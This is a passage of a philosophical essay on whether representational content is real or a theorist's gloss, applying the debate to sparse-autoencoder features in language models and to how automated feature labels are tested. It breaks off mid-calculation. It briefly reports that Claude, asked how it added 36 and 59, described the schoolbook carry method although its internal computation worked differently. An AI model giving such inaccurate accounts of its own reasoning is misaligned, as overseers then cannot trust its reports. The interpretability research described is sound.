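The comparison between the planets shows that content isn't essential to a mechanism if theorists identify the mechanism by its computations and hardware. A content realist can accept this. Causal and teleological theorists already think that an organism's surroundings help fix what its states represent, so they can hold that Visua represents edges, that Twin Visua represents shadows, and that neither content depends on the textbook's author.

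Edgedows are more troublesome for the realist because they give Visua a second candidate content even on Earth. An edgedow is an edge or a shadow, and Egan points out that "edgedow" is as respectable as "edge" from a naturalistic point of view. Suppose that a shadow in dim light triggers Visua's state here. The state is wrong if it represents edges but right if it represents edgedows. A realist has to explain why "edge" is the real content, and the explanation can't be that the edge description is more popular. The natural answer is that tracking edges is what made Visua useful on Earth. But that is a teleological answer, and it has to avoid the trouble that such answers have had with flies.

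### The barometer

Orlandi charges that the claim about inessential content begs the question, and uses the aneroid barometer as an example. It measures air pressure, but it can also serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. A falling reading may mean that bad weather is coming or that the person carrying the instrument has climbed a hill. The moving parts are the same in both cases, but someone who sorts instruments by what they measure will put a barometer and an altimeter into different kinds. Orlandi likewise wants to sort mental states by what they represent and what they are designed to represent within their own system. On that sorting, Visua and Twin Visua have states of different kinds, rather than states of the same kind with different contents.

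The charge seems fair, because Egan's claim depends on how cognitive science sorts its states, which the barometer example can't show. The example is also slightly awkward for a realist, because people decide whether a barometer is an altimeter. Nobody makes that decision for a visual system, so a realist needs evolution or learning to determine its function instead.

Orlandi also argues, more simply and more persuasively, that a state can have genuine meaning in one system even if it could have meant something else, or nothing at all, in another. A dentist might have become a plumber, but she is still a dentist. An argument that content is unreal therefore has to rest on indeterminacy.

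### Whether real content has to be determinate

Orlandi also rejects the indeterminacy argument, following Ramsey's *Defending Representation Realism* (2021). The fact that nobody can specify exactly what an animal's neurons represent doesn't imply that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. The way the mechanism operates, and the system and environment it operates in, make some contents much more plausible than others.

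Egan argues that the natural facts fit several contents, and that learning more of these facts wouldn't necessarily settle which content is correct. An objection that concerns only people's ignorance of the correct content therefore misses her argument. She agrees that the facts exclude most candidates, which is why nobody can interpret a visual system as tracking the Dow Jones index, but her argument requires only that two remain. Orlandi is right, though, that a state with two or three candidate contents is far from having no content.

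Bergman develops this thought into a form of realism. He accepts that the frog's state is indeterminate between several contents but denies that this is a defect in the theory that implies it. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but it is still meaningful, and applying it to a man with a full head of hair would be wrong. Similarly, the frog's state may be unsettled between flies and frog food, but it doesn't represent distant helicopters. Bergman contrasts this with a problem that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein, in which everything a speaker has done with a word so far is compatible with any future use. That would make meaning impossible, whereas the frog's candidates form a limited range, from what the frog can detect to what does it good. He suggests that the state may have all of these contents, and that the remaining dispute is about which one to call "the content".

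If this is right, error doesn't require determinate content. Suppose an electrode triggers the frog's state in an empty tank. The state is then wrong on every candidate, so a realist can call it a mistake without choosing among them. An ordinary fly makes the state right on every candidate. Only the cases in between are unsettled. (Bergman concedes that the analogy with vagueness is imperfect, partly because some representations may lack clear cases of this kind.)

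The premise that real content must be determinate therefore seems too strong. The drawback of rejecting it is that a frog snapping at a pellet, the standard example of a frog making a mistake, is no longer definitely making one on Bergman's view.

### Rival answers for the toad

Other realists think that one answer is correct and try to find it. Neander defended hers in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), using neuroscientists' work on how toads catch prey. When something shaped like a worm moves across a toad's view, T5-2 cells in its optic tectum fire, and the toad snaps. The cells also fire at moving wormlike objects that are neither flies nor food, but not at flies or food that don't look like a moving worm. Neander concluded that the cells represent a moving wormlike stimulus at a particular place.

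*Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of the book, identifies two principles behind this conclusion. A perceptual representation must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and the visual system must extract the content from the retina by further processing. Neander also argued from error. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system is working as it should, and she found it strange to say that it had made an error.

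However, the toad is causally sensitive to the pattern of light on its retina as well as to the worm, so Neander's reasoning may imply that this pattern is the content. She tried to block this conclusion, but Bergman reports that many critics think she failed.

Theories based on what makes an animal's behaviour successful tend to err in the opposite direction. Neander argued against Millikan using the example of a male hoverfly chasing a female. If the content of his visual state includes everything the chase needs to produce descendants, he represents a fertile female who will live long enough to lay viable eggs, and he misrepresents her if a bat is about to eat her.

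Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* offers a more careful theory of this sort. Shea asks which conditions explain why evolution or learning preserved a piece of behaviour, and he counts only those whose role in the explanation is "unmediated". The frog's state correlates with little black things, but this explains the frog's success only given the further fact that little black things in its environment are usually nutritious. The state's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the success without that further fact. Shea therefore takes "nutritious flying object" to be the content, for toads as well as frogs.

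Egan objects that this preference belongs to the theorist. An explanation that needs fewer facts is easier to follow, but the frog's state correlates with both flies and small dark moving things, and the two correlations are equally objective. The frog exploits both at once because flies and small dark moving things normally occur together in its environment.

Shea replies that the distinction is about causes, not ease of explanation. What the frog eats helps it survive by being nutritious, not by being black. Similarly, an object's volume may correlate with its mass, but the mass tips the scales. In another of his examples, a rat sets off from a place in a maze and finds food, which reinforces the behaviour. A cell that was firing at the time may correlate with the rat's being at that place, with a black dot on the floor there, and with a certain arrangement of landmarks. The rat reached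 the food because it started from that place, so the place is the content. Shea concedes that it may be unclear whether the cause of a frog's survival is the fly or the flying nutritious object.

Shea seems right that what keeps a frog alive doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But Neander can appeal to equally objective facts about what makes the cells fire. They respond to whether something looks like a moving worm, not to whether it is nutritious. Shea's facts explain why the behaviour persisted, while Neander's explain what triggers it now. According to Orlandi, Egan's book treats the dispute this way and takes neither description to be strictly correct. "Nutritious flying object" suits someone who wants to know how the toad's visual system evolved, and "moving wormlike stimulus" suits someone who wants to know how it works today.

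A realist who wants a single answer has to show that one of these causal relations fixes content and the other doesn't. Intuition is little help in choosing between them, because, as Bergman observes, people expect content to make sense of what an animal does, which favours food as the content, and also to reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favours small dark moving things. In a conference handout, Pautz suggests treating the dispute as one about which notion of representation is most useful for explanation in cognitive science. The two sides could then investigate that question, but Egan could reply that the most useful notion depends on what one is trying to explain.

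### Responses and experience

Some philosophers would narrow the candidates with other kinds of fact, such as how a creature responds to what it sees. In *Representationalism Defended*, Mohan Matthen notes that when people see the pattern of light and shade that a ball produces, they cup their hands to pick up the object and expect it to roll downhill. Matthen argues that if such responses turned out to be innate, the visual system itself would be treating the pattern as a sphere, and this would not be a commentary added by theorists.

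A theorist has more chances to exclude candidate contents when a creature can do many different things with a state, as people can. A frog snaps at flies, food and small dark moving things in the same way, so we can't tell from its snapping which of these its state represents. Bergman makes the related claim that human beliefs can have determinate contents because they take part in inferences. If so, the frog is a poor guide to how indeterminate content is in more complicated systems.

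Terence Horgan and George Graham propose instead that conscious experience fixes the contents of conscious states, and that only one way of assigning contents to all the unconscious states will then make the whole system rationally coherent. Egan replies that researchers ascribe content without consulting experience. The psychologist Randy Gallistel studied how a Tunisian desert ant forages, including its successes and failures, and concluded that it represents its own position. He didn't need to know whether the ant had any experiences. But experience could help fix content, as Horgan and Graham claim, even if scientists don't consult it when they ascribe content. Horgan and Graham still have to show that only one assignment is coherent, and they describe themselves only as fairly optimistic about that.

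### Indeterminate, dependent on interests, or absent

The indeterminacy argument could support conclusions of different strengths. The weakest is that content is indeterminate. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls a theory of content indeterminate if some representation meets its conditions for having two or more contents. His example is a crude theory on which a thought is about any fact that helped to cause it. If he thinks that his mother is tall while visiting his parents for Christmas, the theory allows the thought to be about her height or about the visit, but not about Neil Armstrong. This indeterminacy doesn't depend on anyone's interests, so a content realist can accept it.

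It is a further claim that content depends on interests. The frog and the edgedows make it plausible that theorists choose among candidate contents. A realist can agree but add that the state really has several contents, and theorists only choose which to mention. To rule this out, Egan needs the premise that real content is determinate, or some other reason to deny that the unchosen candidates were already contents. Even if she is right, once a theorist has settled on "fly", whether the thing in front of the frog is a fly is a matter of fact, not the theorist's choice.

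The most radical conclusion is that there is no content at all. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that informational correlations can't produce content, even with the help of biological functions, and they recommend explaining cognition without mental representations. Egan keeps content but confines it to the gloss. Ramsey argues that deflationary accounts like hers either fail to capture scientific practice or collapse, some into realism and others into eliminativism, the view that there are no mental representations. Indeterminacy doesn't settle whether realism or eliminativism is right, because finding three candidate contents for a frog's state is no better evidence that the state has no content than that it has all three.

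## What the Golden Gate Bridge label adds to the network's mathematics

Philosophers argue about the frog with only a partial idea of what its neurons compute. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is much better documented. Researchers with access to the network can calculate the feature's activation on any text, change it, and see what happens to the output. Since they can do this while identifying the feature only by its number, it isn't obvious what the words "Golden Gate Bridge" add.

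### What activates the feature

The results date from May 2024, and Claude 3 Sonnet is now several generations old. Templeton and colleagues show five of the passages that activate the feature most strongly. In one, somebody hurries to see the bridge before sunset. Another seems to be about a different bridge that people often compare to the Golden Gate Bridge because of its colour.

The bridge feature doesn't depend on English. The researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. On each sentence, the feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the SAE.

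The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text. Some features are active on almost any picture, so the researchers ignored those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the rest, the bridge feature was the most active on an image of the bridge. The next two were features for places, things and phone numbers in San Francisco.

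To measure how well the label fits, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to grade about 1,000 of the feature's activations on this scale:

- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole context.
- 1: the label is only vaguely related to the context, or relates to a part of it far from the activating text.
- 2: the label is loosely related to the activating text, or relates to the context near it.
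- 3: the label cleanly identifies the activating text.

The grader judged all the strong activations highly consistent with the label. The grades fell as the activations weakened, and some of the weaker activations were responses to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. The researchers checked some of the grades by hand. They had picked this feature and three others because they looked easy to interpret, so its grades are weak evidence about the average feature.

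The grades measure only specificity, which is roughly how often the bridge comes up when the feature is active. Sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the bridge comes up, was harder for the researchers to measure, partly because it is difficult to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept. They offer the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

### What the feature causes

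Clamping a feature means holding its activation at a chosen value regardless of the input. Asked about its physical form, Claude usually replies that it is an AI and has none. Anthropic reported in its announcement of the research that Claude answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when the bridge feature was clamped high.

Anthropic then made a model with the feature amplified available online for 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. According to Anthropic, when asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it would write about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had not retrained the model or prompted it to pretend to be a bridge.

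These results are informative because nothing guaranteed that the feature's effects would match its label. A feature's effects come from its decoder direction, which is separate from the encoder weights that determine when it is active. Templeton and colleagues chose the label from the activating passages alone, and the model's output still concerned the bridge when they clamped the feature on prompts where it would normally have been inactive.

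Other features show how much triggers and effects can differ. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared features' encoder weights and decoder directions with the vocabularies of three open models. The encoder comparison shows which input words tend to activate a feature, and the decoder comparison shows which output words the feature makes more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early-layer features matched a coherent group of input words, but almost none matched a coherent group of output words. By the final layer, more than half matched a group of output words, and hardly any matched a group of input words. A label based only on activating passages would therefore reveal little about what many of the late features do.

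Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum also shows more about what its direction can do than about what the feature normally does. A gentler test is to set a feature to zero on a prompt where it is already active. Templeton and colleagues did this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Five features contributed most to the answer "Sacramento", and the researchers had labelled them Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Los Angeles Lakers. The California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

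### Which parts belong to the theory

Extending Egan's account to the bridge feature is fairly easy at first, as a comparison with Marr's filter shows:

| | Marr's filter | The bridge feature |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | a structure built from zero-crossings | a direction in the activations of Claude's middle layer |
| Function | the Laplacian of a Gaussian | a weighted sum of the activation vector plus a constant, with negative results set to zero |
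| Ecological component | sharp changes in intensity usually come from physical changes in the scene | strong activations usually come from text about the bridge or pictures of it |
| Capacity to be explained | seeing what is where | unspecified |
| Gloss | "edge" | "Golden Gate Bridge" |

On this sorting, the Greek sentences, the pictures and the grades all belong to the ecological component, because they are facts about what the feature's activity correlates with in the text and images the network normally receives. The name is added to these facts, and the clamping experiment would have produced the same output if everyone had kept calling the feature 31164353.

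The function is a weaker match. Someone who understands the Laplacian of a Gaussian can see why its output crosses zero where the light intensity changes fastest, but nobody can tell from looking at several thousand weights that the result will be large for a Greek sentence about a bridge. Every feature in the SAE computes the same kind of sum, and only the weights and constants differ. Claude itself may not compute this sum.

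A bigger problem is that the capacity is unspecified. For Egan, patterns of activation in a neural network count as representations only if they have a causal role in a particular capacity and a gloss assigns them contents. The bridge feature has an assigned content, and the clamping shows that its direction can affect the output, but "producing text" is too broad a capacity to guide the choice of a content. The Kobe Bryant features meet the condition better, because the capacity is naming the right capital and the researchers measured how much each feature contributed.

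If the bridge feature does meet the condition, then assigning it a content was part of what made it a representation, and the researchers didn't simply discover a representation and name it. A content realist will find this absurd. It is less odd on Egan's view, because the direction and its effects existed before the researchers labeled them, and "representation" is a word for vehicles that theorists have interpreted.

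### Four candidates for the content

The label could be shorthand for at least four different contents, and each suits a different purpose.

If you want to explain how Claude can give a tourist useful advice about a real landmark, you will probably want the content to be the bridge itself. The results on languages and images support this choice, since a Greek sentence and a photograph share no words and the bridge is the obvious link between them.

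If you are studying how the network processes its input, "a mention or picture of the bridge" is more natural, because Claude's only contact with the bridge is through text and images, much as a toad's only visual contact with a worm is through its retina. The feature's strong activation on the passage about the other bridge is a mistake if its content is that the passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge, but accurate if its content is that the passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

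Someone who wants to account for all of the feature's activity, including its weak activations on other landmarks, may prefer "San Francisco sights". The features with the most similar directions include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. But "San Francisco sights" is still too narrow, because the feature also activates weakly on similar bridges and other monuments.

Researchers who want to predict or steer the output may be most interested in the feature's effects, so for them its content might be that the text is likely to continue with the bridge. Egan draws the same contrast for the frog, where "fly" emphasises what causes the state and "frog food" emphasises its later effects. "Likely to continue with the bridge" describes Golden Gate Claude very well. It fits ordinary text less well, because the feature is strongly active on the last word of "The Golden Gate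 Bridge", when the writer has just named the bridge and may well move on to something else.

A realist might hope to settle the matter by looking at the other features. On that same word, "Bridge", the five most active features were, in order:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge feature
2. a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages
3. a feature for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
4. a feature for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
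5. a feature for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

One could argue that the Golden Gate Bridge feature must be about the bridge itself, since other features seem to cover the phrase and landmarks in general. This is a good reason to choose that label, but it depends partly on the SAE. The smallest of the three SAEs has one San Francisco feature, the next has two, and the largest has eleven. So the other features available to narrow down a feature's content change with the number of features the researchers decided to train.

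All four candidates also assume that the content is a thing or a topic. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some features may correspond to whole propositions, to attitudes, or to properties of the system itself. This feature may be one of them, since Claude claimed to be the bridge, which none of the four candidates would have led anyone to expect. But the feature's effect varied with the question, from mentioning a toll to telling a love story, so "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" isn't a good general label either.

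### The weak activations

The most direct objection to the label is that it describes only a small part of what the feature does. Most of the feature's activations are weak, and the text that produces a typical activation has nothing to do with the bridge.

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages. Fifty activate it strongly, and all of them are about the bridge. The other 950 activate it weakly, and 200 of those are about the bridge. The label then fits 100 percent of the strong cases but only 25 percent of all cases.

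One could also weight each passage by its activation. If the strong passages average 10 and the weak ones 0.5, and the weak bridge passages are typical of the weak ones, the total is 50 × 10 + 950 × 0.5 = 975. The bridge passages account for 50 × 10 + 200 × 0.5 = 600 of this, or about 62 percent. Someone who wants an alert only when the feature is strongly active can rely on the 100 percent figure. If they instead guess from a weak activation that a passage is about the bridge, they should expect to be right about 21 percent of the time.

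Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried about the weak activations. They argue that the strongest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour, and they report that rounding small activations down to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. They also suggest several possible reasons why weak activations fit the label less well, and these have quite different implications for a weak activation on a passage about Alcatraz:

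- Claude may use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence. The Alcatraz activation would then be a tentative guess that the bridge is present, and the label could stand.
- The feature may be strongest for central examples of a concept and weaker for related ideas. Its content would then be broader than the label.
- The SAE may have failed to separate two features that are distinct in Claude. The mistake would then be in the researchers' tool.
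- Directions that aren't quite at right angles may interfere with one another, so that Claude itself has trouble activating the feature on exactly the right text.
- The label may be slightly wrong, in a way that only becomes obvious at low activations.

The researchers don't choose between these explanations. The first two assume that the feature represents something, so a graph of activation strengths alone can't show which of them is right.

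Treating only strong activations as the vehicle might avoid the problem, but justifying that cut-off would require showing that Claude's later layers ignore the weak ones. Egan's adder groups a range of voltages into one state only because differences within the range don't affect what the machine does next. The rounding result doesn't show this for the bridge feature, because it concerns how well the SAE rebuilds the activation vector.

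The objection assumes that a good label has to fit most activations, a standard people don't usually apply. A fire alarm that mostly goes off because of burnt toast is still a fire alarm, because somebody installed it to detect fires. But nobody installed the bridge feature to detect anything, so a defender of the label has to explain why the rare strong activations matter more than the common weak ones. One possible explanation is that training shaped the direction for the strong activations, but this is a realist's answer and nobody has shown it to be true. Another is that the strong activations are the ones researchers care about, which is the kind of answer Egan would expect.

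### Adding 36 and 59

Some labels stay much closer to the mathematics. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They found their features with a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the results of some of the network's own processing steps. Slightly simplified, the model works along two routes at once:

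1. Some features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and others to the rough sizes of the two numbers.
2. A feature labelled "_6 + _9" is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. Another is active when a number near 36 is added to a number near 60.
3. The "_6 + _9" feature activates one for sums that end in 5. The other activates one for sums near 92.
4. The two results combine to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

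When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. So they couldn't have found these labels by asking the model.

They could, however, check the labels exhaustively. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, plots the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and calls these plots complete descriptions of the features as functions on these problems. If the "_6 + _9" label were perfectly accurate, the feature would be active on exactly 200 sums, those in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The Golden Gate Bridge label can't be checked this way, because nobody could list every possible text about the bridge.

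The mathematics also explains why the network needs a feature like "_6 + _9". A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. If the first number contributes u and the second contributes v, then:

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

Both sides contain the same four terms. If a feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are above its threshold, so at least one bracket on the right must be too. The feature is then also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers, and the network needs an intermediate step, such as a feature for a particular pair of digits.

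When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in that column would have given 92. They warn against reading too much into such patterns.

The "_6 + _9" feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The "_6 + _9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the model had to predict that it would end at minute 45.

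This is the pattern Egan describes with vector subtraction, which can guide an arm towards a cup or a sailor towards treasure. The feature's mathematical content stays the same while its cognitive content changes from a year to a minute. Labelling the feature "publication year" would be a mistake, even for someone who had only seen it active in citations.

A label can use mathematical words without describing the network's mathematics. Templeton and colleagues found an addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on the names of computer functions that add numbers. When they clamped it to five times its maximum on code that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude gave the answer as 3 and said that the code returned a sum. "Addition" here describes what the code in Claude's input does, so the label is closer to "edge" than to the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

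The label "_6 + _9" connects the feature's trigger to its effect through arithmetic. Anyone who knows that the numbers being added end in 6 and 9 can work out that the answer should end in 5. "Golden Gate Bridge" also describes both trigger and effect, but no rule lets a reader infer the effect from the trigger, so researchers had to find it by experiment.

### Whether the label is a placeholder

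The label "Golden Gate Bridge" may be what Egan calls a placeholder for a function that nobody has worked out yet. She adds that "gloss" isn't really the right word at that stage, because there may be little or no theory to gloss.

"Explanatory gloss" is a fair description of the Golden Gate Bridge label as it stood in 2024. In its announcement of the feature, Anthropic wrote that understanding a model's representations "doesn't tell us how it uses them", and that researchers still had to find the circuits the features belong to. Templeton and colleagues compare automatically generated labels to variable names, which help people read a program but don't change how it runs. Researchers could also use the bridge label to decide what to test next, such as sentences in Greek and pictures of the bridge.

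If the label is a placeholder, finding the circuit should let researchers replace the label with something more like "_6 + _9". The closest evidence is another example in Lindsey and colleagues' paper, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Although they had found a good part of the circuit, they still labeled its features "Texas" and "capital".

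Egan could reply that the circuit does compute a function, which pairs states with their capitals. If you replaced the states and cities with arbitrary numbers, so that 17 goes with 42, the function would be the same and the names would be a gloss on it. This seems right, but the function is a list of unrelated pairs. Knowing that 17 goes with 42 doesn't help you work out what goes with 23, whereas understanding addition lets you work out sums you have never seen. People who read the labels can predict "Sacramento" because they already know some geography.

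The bridge label is useful in the same way, because it lets people apply what they know about the bridge to a direction in a network's activations. Someone who knows that drivers pay a toll to cross it could half expect Golden Gate Claude's advice on how to spend $10, but nobody would have guessed it from the feature's number, 31164353. The label is only temporary if a compact function can replace it, as one can for the last digit of a sum. A full description of what the network computes for a landmark might be little more than a long list of associations, and researchers would still need the name to make sense of it.

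## How labels are tested and how they turn out wrong

People examined the Golden Gate Bridge feature closely, but an SAE can have millions of features, and language models write and check the labels for most of them. Many labels fail closer checks, but most of these failures are not evidence that labels are only glosses.

### How a model writes and scores a label

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the procedure:

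1. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the passages on which it was most active.
2. The language model GPT-4o mini read these passages and wrote a short description of what they had in common, such as "math expressions".
3. The researchers put together a test set of 100 passages. Fifty activated the feature at varying strengths, and the other 50 were random passages that didn't activate it.
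4. A separate GPT-4o mini read the description and predicted which of the 100 passages activated the feature.
5. The label's score was the proportion of correct predictions. Guessing would score about 0.5.

This is called detection scoring. Heap, Lawson and colleagues describe two alternatives in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In simulation scoring, the original method from 2023, a model uses the label to predict the strength of each activation, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In fuzzing, researchers mark some words in each passage, and the model judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

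Labels based only on the strongest activations can be badly wrong about the weak ones, so some researchers now sample the whole range of activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate a feature, with an extra bin for documents that don't activate it. A model writes the label from 10 documents and then predicts the bins of 50 documents. The score is high if the model puts them in roughly the right order.

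The scoring model seems fairly reliable. In a user study reported in *C2R* (2026), GPT-5-mini's judgments matched those of human annotators 97.3 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The relationship between label scores and other measures of a good feature is less clear. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted simulation scoring to image models and found that the standard measures of SAE quality did not correlate with the label scores or with one another.

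### What a high score leaves open

A detection score measures how well a label separates passages that activate a feature from random passages that don't, but a bad label can still score very well.

Suppose a feature is labelled "references to coffee" but actually activates on any word beginning with "coff". Of the 50 active passages in the test set, perhaps 48 mention coffee and two mention coffins. A judge who relies on the label will get the two coffin passages wrong and everything else right, so the label scores 0.98.

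Now suppose the feature is active on only half of all mentions of coffee. All 50 active passages mention coffee. The 50 inactive passages are random, so they probably include none of the mentions that the feature misses, and the label scores 1.

Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages can also make a label look more reliable than it would be on ordinary text. If a judge using the label classifies 96 percent of each kind correctly, the label scores 0.96. But suppose the feature is active on only one passage in 1,000 in ordinary text. The judge will probably pick out that passage along with about 40 inactive ones, so only about 2 percent of the passages it picks will activate the feature.

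Lamsiyah and colleagues count a few selected passages that activate the feature as weak evidence for a label, and successful predictions on unseen passages as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires testing the label on passages that resemble the concept but aren't examples of it, and showing that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The usual scoring procedure therefore provides moderate evidence at best, and only about what activates the feature, since it doesn't involve changing the feature to see how the model's output changes.

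A label can fall short in three ways:

- It is false if the correlation it implies doesn't hold.
- It is incomplete if the correlation holds only for some texts or some strengths of activation, or if the label describes what activates the feature but not what the feature does.
- It is optional if another label, with different accuracy conditions, fits all the same facts equally well.

Only optional labels are evidence for the view that labels are glosses. Egan and a content realist both expect some labels to be false, because both think a proposed content has to fit what the state tracks. They can also agree that a label leaves something out. They disagree about cases where the facts are known and more than one label still fits.

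### False labels

A simple way to catch a false label is to write new text that fits it and see whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports this test on two labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. One label was about third-person singular verbs, but text written to fit it didn't activate the feature, which was triggered by the word "Hates" in film titles. The other was about web development instructions. Text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature either, but text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

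Raphael Ronge, Markus Maier and Frederick Eberhardt looked for failures in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The title of their paper, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, refers to a layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" that was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin".

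The feature's effects also fitted the letters. Given the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model continued with "coffin". When the researchers steered the feature downwards, the model used words like "casket" instead. Similarly, a feature labelled as about Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals".

Another label was "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". The feature was active on text about dangerous noise and new ideas, as the label suggests, but also on text about a photographer getting the right exposure for a sunset. Steering the feature downwards made the model avoid the word "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings. Another feature, labelled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens.

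Some labels described their features well. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and was more active on sentences more closely related to coffee. When Ronge and colleagues steered it upwards, the model's favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. But the feature missed some coffee terms, such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". They also found features for regret, lists and hypothetical statements that behaved as labelled.

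Ronge and colleagues chose these examples and didn't sample features systematically, so we can't estimate from their results what proportion of labels are false. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use features for safety. That seems right as an argument about how far to trust an unchecked label.

The coffee label in layer 29 is true if it means only that the feature is active on coffee, but most readers would also take it to mean that the feature isn't active on unrelated things, which is false. (Whether the feature itself makes a mistake about coffins is a separate question.) On either reading, the case doesn't support the gloss view. "Words containing 'coff'" predicts both the activation on "coffin" and the switch to "casket", while "coffee" predicts neither, so the evidence favours the first label whatever anyone wants to explain.

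### How common the failures are

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent estimate. It studied all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Each feature had labels from three language models. Three people with interpretability research experience each spent about two hours judging features and pairs of features by hand, while a simple classifier learned from their judgments and sorted the rest.

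The three experts' results were similar. Between 45 and 51 percent of features had labels that matched what activated them. For another 43 to 46 percent, the activating passages had no coherent pattern, so no short label would have been true. In most of the remaining cases, the label missed a pattern in the wording, such as a shared part of a word, or in the context, such as a topic or tone.

These percentages are rough. Each expert assigned only about 85 to 106 features to a final category by hand. Kim and colleagues compared the results with more careful judgments of 233 features, on a 0-to-1 measure that weights each category equally. The experts' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. Those 233 features were harder than average for the classifier, but I would still read "45 to 51 percent" as "roughly half".

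When the researchers in the same comparison sorted features by fixed cut-offs, mainly on automatic label scores, 58 percent of the features with no coherent pattern were classed as well explained.

People make mistakes about labels too. One expert read the label "missing", thought few of the passages matched it and marked the feature as badly explained. A closer look showed that the passages did match, because they contained phrases such as "citation omitted".

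### Labels that cover only some of the text

A label can be true of every passage that activates a feature and still be a poor guide to which passages will activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, using features from a roughly million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating passages and asked it to write 10 new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity was the proportion of the new passages that activated it.

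They didn't show the model a label because, in early trials, adding the automatic descriptions had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Some descriptions were apparently too general, which is itself a small piece of evidence against the labels.

Most features did well, but some with high-scoring labels did not. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (about 2 percent) were active on a fifth or fewer. The researchers had kept only 2,061 of their original 10,000 features, leaving out those that were rarely active and those that often stopped being active when a passage was shortened. The percentages may be different for the features they left out.

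To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had simply written bad passages, Tian and colleagues asked human annotators to compare passages with a feature's activating examples, without telling them where each passage came from. The annotators rated 79 percent of the new passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that did activate it. So a better label wouldn't have helped much in these cases, because people usually couldn't see any difference for the label to describe.

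One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature is inactive because a more specific one has taken over part of its work. The SAE's training penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation vector for a passage about algebra is m + a, where m is a direction for mathematics in general and a is a direction for algebra in particular. Let both have length 1 and be at right angles. The SAE could rebuild the vector in two ways:

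- It could use a mathematics feature with direction m and an algebra feature with direction a, both active at strength 1. The penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ.
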